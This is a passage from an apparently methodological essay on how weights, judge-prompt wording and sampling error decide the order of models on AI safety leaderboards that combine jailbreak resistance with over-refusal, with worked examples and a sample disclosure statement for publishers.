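When a benchmark averages results over harmful and harmless prompts together, the share of harmful prompts is the weight on safety. Claude-4.5 and GPT-5 have a break-even weight of 0.403 on the jailbreak and over-refusal tests. If they performed the same way on a combined benchmark of 1,000 prompts, GPT-5 would rank first with 400 harmful prompts and Claude-4.5 would rank first with 410. Someone assembling a dataset might choose 400 or 410 based only on how many usable prompts were available.

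Deniz and colleagues average tests instead of pooling prompts, so a test doesn't get more weight for having more prompts. Their over-refusal tests contain 3,090 prompts and their safety alignment tests 5,693. Pooling the prompts would have given safety alignment 65% of the weight, enough to put Grok 4 ahead of Gemini 3 if the group scores stayed the same.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, measured how much this kind of choice matters on a real leaderboard. They tested ten models on 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, using simulated conversations about subjects such as health, learning and relationships. A model passes a positive metric by showing a beneficial behaviour and a negative metric by avoiding a harmful one. The main results weight every conversation equally, and each metric produces the same number of conversations,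 so a benchmark with more metrics counts for more.

The Stanford Taxonomy benchmark supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics, which gives it 31% of the weight in the pooled negative score. KORA, a child-safety benchmark, accounts for another 21%. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave equal weight to each of the 25 benchmarks with negative metrics, these shares fell to 4% each. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from second to fourth on the negative score, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. In total, four of the 45 pairs of models switched order. On the positive score, where no benchmark has more than about 14% of the weight, the order of the ten models did not change.

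GPT-5.6 Terra led Luna by 75.1% to 74.9% on positive metrics, but removing either the KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy benchmark reversed their order. On negative metrics, Terra led by 2.1 points and stayed ahead whichever benchmark was removed. Resampling the metrics gave a consistent result, as the 95% interval for Terra's lead included zero on positive metrics (−1.3 to 1.7 points) but not on negative metrics (0.4 to 3.8 points).

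The explicit weight between benefits and harms has little effect on this ranking. The positive and negative scores order only four of the 45 pairs of models differently, and Terra leads on both, so it ranks first at any weight. ImpactBench does not force a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal, and the models that help users most also tend to avoid harm best. On a leaderboard like this one, an evaluator who tests only the weight between the two scores learns little, because the number of metrics in each benchmark can reorder models within each score.

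### The judge's instructions

Most safety scores depend on another model's judgement of whether a response is harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters. Zhang collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, then had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify the same responses with 12 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for a claim-by-claim assessment, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Half gave the judge the role of a safety expert, and half used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each combination and kept the definition of harm the same throughout.

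The share of responses that the judge called harmful varied widely, from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3. Over all 12 prompts, the average swing across the six models was 13.4 percentage points. Among three versions of the same kind of prompt, the models' largest swings averaged 10.8 points, so most of the effect came from rewording that was supposed to make no difference.

The rankings changed much less than the scores. The mean Kendall's tau between the safety rankings from different prompts was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models reversed. A stricter prompt tends to raise the harmful rate of most models together, which preserves much of the order. The reversals mainly involved models with similar rates. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed between at least two of the prompts in 84% of resamples. Zhang describes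 MiniMax M2's place as the safest model as stable, but the paper's figures show that the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 also differed between at least two of the prompts in 52% of resamples.

A stable safety ranking can still produce an unstable combined ranking, because the combined ranking also depends on the size of the safety gap. GPT-4.1 was safer than DeepSeek V3 under all 12 prompts, but the gap ranged from 10.1 to 32.3 points. Suppose DeepSeek V3 were 10 points more helpful. The break-even weight on safety would be 10/(10 + 10.1) = 0.50 under the prompt with the smallest gap and 10/(10 + 32.3) = 0.24 under the one with the largest. An evaluator using a safety weight of 0.4 would rank DeepSeek V3 first under the first prompt and GPT-4.1 first under the second, even though GPT-4.1 is safer under both. A tau of 0.89 on safety alone therefore probably understates the effect of judge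 wording on a combined score.

In a further experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models, and the mean tau fell to 0.74. The drop cannot be attributed to the judge models alone, because each judge received different prompts. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts for copyright requests but did not change for harassment requests. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so the mix of requests partly determines how much the judge's wording matters.

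Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so the study cannot show which prompt is best. An evaluator also cannot assume that a judge will follow a deliberate change to the rules. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, cites a benchmark by Alloula and colleagues that gave judges modified definitions of safety. The judges changed 5% of their verdicts on average, although applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%.

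### Sampling error

An evaluator chooses how many prompts to use, but chance determines whether those prompts favour a particular model. Sampling error differs from the other sources of instability because more data reduces it and nobody has a reason to prefer one random draw to another.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of tasks affects rankings, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests capability rather than safety, but the method works for any benchmark that publishes results for each task. They drew tasks at random with replacement and ranked the models again on the drawn tasks, repeating this 5,000 times. Each drawn task included every model's result on it, which preserved the correlation between the models' errors. A model's bootstrap rank probability is the share of resamples in which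 it takes a given rank.

Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Each came first in only about 30% of the resamples, and the third-ranked system came first in 26%. The middle 80% of the leaders' ranks ran from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues group systems into a tier when their rank intervals overlap, and the top tier contained 13 of the 173 systems. The top tier had more than one model in 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined.

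Ranking also inflates the winner's score, because the model in first place has probably had some luck as well as ability. Xu and colleagues estimate this "winner's curse" at 0.9 points for the two leading models. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

The rank probabilities only approximate how the models would rank on a new set of 500 tasks. To deal with near-ties, Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, here 268. That makes the noise in each resample about 37% larger than in the full test, so the method may overstate the uncertainty when the models' abilities really differ by a small amount. But the method also reuses the recorded responses and verdicts, so it leaves out the error that comes from variation between runs of the models or the judge.

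### Varying weights and sampling error together

An evaluator could study the weights and scores together by drawing new values for each in every simulation, as SMAA does when the scores are uncertain, and reporting how often each model wins. But the resulting percentage combines uncertainty in the scores with differences in the weights. If Claude-4.5 beats GPT-5 in 60% of the draws, a reader can't tell whether the tests are too small to separate the models or whether people with different priorities should choose different ones.

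It is better to keep the weights fixed while the scores vary:

1. Choose a set of weight vectors, such as a grid or the priorities of a few kinds of user.
2. Resample the prompts within each test, keep all the models' results on a prompt together, and recompute the criterion scores.
3. Rank the models with every weight vector, using the same resampled scores.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the rank probabilities separately for each weight vector.

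The evaluator has to resample prompts separately within each test. Drawing from a single pool of harmful and harmless prompts would change their proportions from one resample to the next, which would also change the weight on safety.

Resampling needs the result for every prompt, but a simple error model can show the idea. Suppose again that every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The chance that Claude-4.5 ranks above GPT-5 then depends on the weight on jailbreak resistance:

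| Weight on jailbreak resistance | Chance that Claude-4.5 ranks above GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 99.6% |

The order of the two models is seriously uncertain only when the weight is near 0.4. Someone who uses a weight of 0.2 can be confident that GPT-5 ranks higher, and someone who uses 0.6 can be confident that Claude-4.5 does. They value safety and helpfulness differently, but the tests are accurate enough for each of them to choose a model.

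Averaging over all weights from 0 to 1 gives Claude-4.5 a 60% chance of ranking higher, which hides this. The variance can still be divided into its two sources. If P(w) is the chance that Claude-4.5 ranks higher at weight w, then

total variance = variance of P(w) across weights + average of P(w) × (1 − P(w))

The last term is due to sampling error. It makes up about 18% of the total here, and differences in the weights account for the other 82%. Four times as many prompts would halve the errors and cut the sampling share to about 9%.

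## How should a leaderboard report what its own choices decided?

Claude-4.5 ranks first among the six models when over-refusal and jailbreak resistance have equal weight. GPT-5 would lead if jailbreak resistance had 40% of the weight, and no weights could put GPT-120B above Claude-4.5. Readers can't learn either fact from the order alone, but a leaderboard's publisher can report both in a few lines.

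The example in this section uses all six models. The published weights are 0.5 each, and the plausible set of weights on jailbreak resistance runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The example's figures are new calculations from the rounded scores of Deniz and colleagues.

### What to publish

A leaderboard should first list its weights as numbers, with the name of whoever chose them and the reason for each. Liu and Ren set a good example in their test of whether models take positions. They give half the weight to the measure they consider hardest to game, and the least to a count of phrases such as "I think", because a model can easily add those. They also state that they tuned no part of the formula against the leaderboard, though readers have to take this on trust.

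The leaderboard should next report the plausible set of weights and the date the evaluator fixed it. The date matters because an evaluator who already knows the break-even weights can set a limit just above or below one of them to get a preferred result. In the example, Gemini 3 leads when the weight is below 0.246, so a lower limit of 0.25 leaves two possible leaders, while a limit of 0.24 leaves three. The 0.25 limit was chosen after the break-even weights were known, which is harmless in an illustration but would not be in a real leaderboard.

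The report can then divide the 15 pairs of models by what decided their order:

| What decides the order | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One model dominates the other | 2 | 13% |
| Neither dominates, but the order holds throughout the plausible set | 7 | 47% |
| The chosen weights | 6 | 40% |

A reader can dispute the order of the dominated pairs only by disputing the scores. A reader who accepts the scores can still dispute the next seven pairs by rejecting the range of weights. The order of the last six depends on the evaluator's priorities, so a reader with different priorities can disagree with it while accepting both the scores and the range.

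For StoreBench, the online-shop test, the same division would put 20 of the 21 pairs in the first row. The remaining pair reversed when Raghuvanshi and colleagues weighted reliability heavily.

An evaluator can find exactly which pairs of models keep the same order under every allowed weighting, without drawing weights at random. One model's lead over another is linear in the weights, so over a set of weights with straight edges, the lead is smallest at a corner. If a pair has the same order at every corner, it has that order throughout the set. With three criteria and a minimum weight of 0.2 on each, there are three corners to check. Claude-4.5 leads GPT-5 at all three, by 0.16, 5.72 and 6.12 points, so it ranks higher under every allowed weighting. It leads GPT-4o by 23.36 points at one corner but trails by 0.32 and 0.44 at the other two, so the order of that pair depends on the weights.

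Checking only the corners, where one component has all the weight, shows whether two models can swap places but can miss some of the ranks a model can reach. GPT-5 ranks fourth when jailbreak resistance has no weight and third when it has all the weight, but first when that weight is between 0.246 and 0.403. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark design for the governance of robots and other embodied agents, recommends ranking systems under at least three weight profiles and flagging every reversal. That is a sensible minimum, but three profiles can miss many reversals because the benchmark's formula has 22 free weights.

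The publisher should also print the break-even weight for first place, here 0.403, so readers can see how close the published weights are to producing a different winner. This value doesn't depend on which set of weights the evaluator considers plausible. With three or more criteria, the publisher can instead print the weights closest to the published ones that change the winner.

Each model then needs its best and worst rank within the plausible set, along with its rank acceptability indices. With weights spread evenly over the range, the example gives:

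| Model | Published rank | Best and worst | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 1 | 1–3 | 69% | 21% | 10% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1–2 | 31% | 69% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 | 3 | 2–5 | – | 10% | 41% | 35% | 14% | – |
| GPT-120B | 4 | 3–6 | – | – | 49% | 9% | 22% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 4–5 | – | – | – | 56% | 44% | – |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5–6 | – | – | – | – | 20% | 80% |

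The indices matter most for GPT-120B. Its published rank is fourth, but it ranks fourth in only 9% of the range and third in about half.

If readers use the ranking for a particular decision, the publisher can report how often that decision stays the same when the weights change. Chen and Jagadish propose a distance for which someone lists the decisions that matter, and how much each matters, before measuring stability. They test it on basketball awards given to 15 players at three levels. Under random weights, the same 15 players win awards in 6.2% of draws, and every player also keeps the same level in 1.2%. With full credit for keeping the levels and half credit for keeping only the recipients, the stability is 0.037. Similarly, a company that plans to try two models learns more from knowing that Claude-4.5 and GPT-5 are the top two in 90% of the range than from Claude-4.5's 69%.

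Finally, a leaderboard should report the scores on each criterion so that readers can apply their own weights. If the totals are weighted sums, readers can recompute them all, but they can't always recompute the figures the publisher derived from those totals. Raghuvanshi and colleagues leave StoreBench's pass rates out of their weight test because they calibrated the pass thresholds for the published weights. A publisher should mark any figures that readers can't recompute.

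### What the summary figures hide

Publishers often condense all this into one or two numbers. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (Baweja, 2026) defines several commonly used ones. PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing, the services that satellite systems such as GPS provide. Baweja simulated seven receiver designs in normal conditions and under four attacks, such as jamming, scored them on seven criteria, and drew 2,000 weight vectors for each condition.

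The top-1 flip rate is the share of draws in which the winner differs from the most frequent winner. In the six-model example it is 31%, the part of the range in which GPT-5 leads. The rate doesn't show which model takes over or by how much it leads. It also doesn't depend on which winner the leaderboard published. If the evaluator had given jailbreak resistance a weight of 0.35, GPT-5 would rank first and lose that place in 69% of the range, but the flip rate would still be 31%. A better measure would be the share of draws in which the winner differs from the published one.

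A rank range runs from a model's best rank to its worst, so a rank that occurs once in 10,000 draws of the weights counts as much as one that occurs in half of them. Suppose a leaderboard ranks only Claude-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3. Across all possible weightings of over-refusal, jailbreak resistance and privacy, each of the four has a range of 1 to 4, but Claude-4.5 comes first under 59% of the weightings and GPT-5 under 3%.

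Mean tau is the average agreement between the ranking from each draw and a reference ranking, usually the one at equal weights. It is 0.78 in the six-model example, even though first place changes in almost a third of the range. Tau counts every pair equally, so reversing one pair among n models lowers it by only

4/(n(n − 1))

Swapping two adjacent models lowers Kendall's tau by 0.13 in a ranking of six models, but by only 0.0003 in a ranking of the 121 that Deniz and colleagues tested. With 121 models, the top two could swap in every draw and mean tau would stay above 0.999 if nothing else moved. Baweja reports a mean tau of 0.90 for the receivers, although changing the weights changes the winner in 22% of draws in normal conditions.

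Pooling the conditions nearly hides the 22% flip rate in normal conditions. Under each attack, the winner changes in only about 1% of draws, because a design with several independent backups beats the others at almost any weights. The flip rate over all five conditions together is 5.3%, which is not close to the rate in any one of them. The pooled rate also depends on how many attacks the study includes. With nine attacks at 1% each instead of four, it would be about 3%, even though the winner in normal conditions would be no more certain. Baweja therefore reports the rate for each condition separately.

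A model leaderboard could make the same mistake by averaging across safety measures. When safety alignment replaces jailbreak resistance, GPT-4o leads the six models throughout the range, so the flip rate is zero. Averaging that with the 31% for jailbreak resistance gives about 15%, and a reader who saw only the average would not learn that the two measures produce different winners.

### A model statement

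Liu and Ren come close to stating plainly what their evaluator's choices decided. They list which conclusions hold when the weights change and which don't, and they call the order of their top three "an artefact of the weights". They also say they would defend two gaps between neighbouring models because the error intervals don't overlap. But the printed intervals for one of these pairs, sixth and seventh place, do overlap (0.530 to 0.684 and 0.418 to 0.589). Readers can catch this mistake because the paper prints the intervals.

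For the two-criterion example, a publisher could write:

> This ranking combines willingness to answer harmless requests with jailbreak resistance, each scored out of 100. We weighted them equally, and before computing any ranking we set a plausible range of 25% to 75% for the weight on jailbreak resistance. Two of the 15 pairs of models stay in the same order at any positive weights, and 7 more do so throughout our range. The order of the other 6 pairs, and which model ranks first, depends on the weights we chose. Claude-4.5 leads when jailbreak resistance has more than 40% of the weight, and GPT-5 leads in the rest of our range. GPT-4o ranks fifth or sixth throughout the range. We also chose the tests and the scoring scales, and other choices could change these results. If your priorities differ from ours, you can compute your own ranking from the scores below.

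A publisher with results for every prompt should add how often Claude-4.5 still leads at equal weights when the prompts are resampled.

### Objections

Many people consult a leaderboard to pick one model, but a little evidence suggests that a single score serves them badly. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer science researchers use leaderboards, concludes that single scores often miss what these researchers need. Seven of its eight participants wanted to see what models cost. Eight researchers are too few to represent all leaderboard users, and their main request was for cost information, which a report on weights does not supply.

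Presentation can answer part of the objection. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) describes a label of six panels, each with an overview and a detailed view. A leaderboard could likewise put the order and the model statement on top and the tables underneath. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interactive version for LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of responses. Readers can change how much each kind of prompt counts.

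But a reader who never opens the details or moves a slider still sees the default order, so the publisher has still chosen the weights for that reader. Showing models as tied wherever their order depends on the weights would help, but the ties don't form neat groups. In the example, the order of Claude-4.5 and Gemini 3 depends on the weights, and so does the order of Gemini 3 and Grok 4, but Claude-4.5 beats Grok 4 throughout the range. Printing each model's best and worst rank beside its place seems better.

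A second worry is that adjustable weights let vendors pick the ones that flatter their models. In the example, three of the six models can lead outright at some weight. But vendors can pick flattering weights with any published table, and the publisher can ask that every claim to first place include the weights behind it. Google would then have to say that Gemini 3 leads when over-refusal has more than 75% of the weight. Fixed weights can be exploited too, since a vendor who knows them can train for the criterion with the most weight.

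Publishers have little control over vendors' advertisements, though, and vendors have other ways to look good. The platform run by Deniz and colleagues lets providers test models privately or make an examination private afterward, and readers can't reweight the hidden scores. Vendors can also game the criteria, some of which reward what a design declares regardless of what it does in the simulator. To show this, Baweja built a simple receiver that merely declares all seven types of protection. At equal weights, it ranks second of the seven designs in normal conditions, although its errors grow without limit under every attack. Publishers should therefore report how they measured each score as well as how they weighted it.

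The most serious objection is that publishers can manufacture a claim of stability through their choice of which weights count as plausible. If the plausible range were 0.42 to 0.58, Claude-4.5 would lead throughout. Baweja decided in advance that the same model should win in at least 95% of draws. The pooled results fell just below that threshold when weights were drawn uniformly (94.7%) and exceeded it when weights were nearly equal (99.6%).

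A leaderboard is equally free to choose its threshold for "stable". *SGA* (2026), a paper on generating educational videos, tests a ranking of 24 systems and calls it stable when the weight on the spatial criterion is between 0.40 and 0.60. Its threshold is a tau of at least 0.877, which is the tau at a weight of 0.40. A threshold of 0.90 would narrow the stable range to 0.45–0.55, and one of 0.80 would widen it to 0.30–0.65.

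Adding weak models is less conspicuous. Suppose the publisher in the example adds three small models that Deniz and colleagues tested: Gemma4-E2B, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3.5-0.8B. None of them can overtake any of the original six within the plausible range.

| | Six models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that the chosen weights decide | 6 of 15 (40%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |
| Mean tau to the equal-weight ranking | 0.78 | 0.90 |
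| Top-1 flip rate | 31% | 31% |

The list now looks much more stable, and first place is exactly as uncertain as before.

Printing the break-even weight is a good defence against both tricks, because neither narrowing the range nor adding a weaker competitor changes it. The publisher can also repeat the count of which pairs the weights decide for the leading models alone. Among the top three models at equal weights, the weights decide two of the three pairs, and adding weak models can't change that. The evaluator still has to decide how many models count as leading. Fixing the plausible set of weights in advance also has weaknesses. Readers can trust the date only if the publisher deposited the limits somewhere it can't edit them, and on a leaderboard that keeps running, whoever sets the limits for a new edition has already seen the old results.

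Readers can also run stability checks, as Asudeh and colleagues intended. With the scores, they can choose their own range of weights and retest the ranking. Few will, but a critic who does can publish the result.

### When one ranking is enough

A deployer that has stated its own weights needs only the ranking those weights produce. If a hospital puts 60% of the weight on jailbreak resistance, Claude-4.5 is its first choice, and the share of other weightings that favour GPT-5 does not affect that choice. The hospital should still check the break-even weight, because an approximate weight close to it, such as "about 40%", does not settle which model ranks first. It also needs to know which scales its weights apply to.

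One fixed ranking is also reasonable in a prize competition whose organisers publish the formula before anyone enters, because entrants who dislike the weights can stay out. It can be nearly as reasonable on a leaderboard for a narrow audience, if the publisher names the audience and asks its members for their weights.

A single number is also safe to report when one model dominates all the others, though Baweja observes that buyers need it least in that case.
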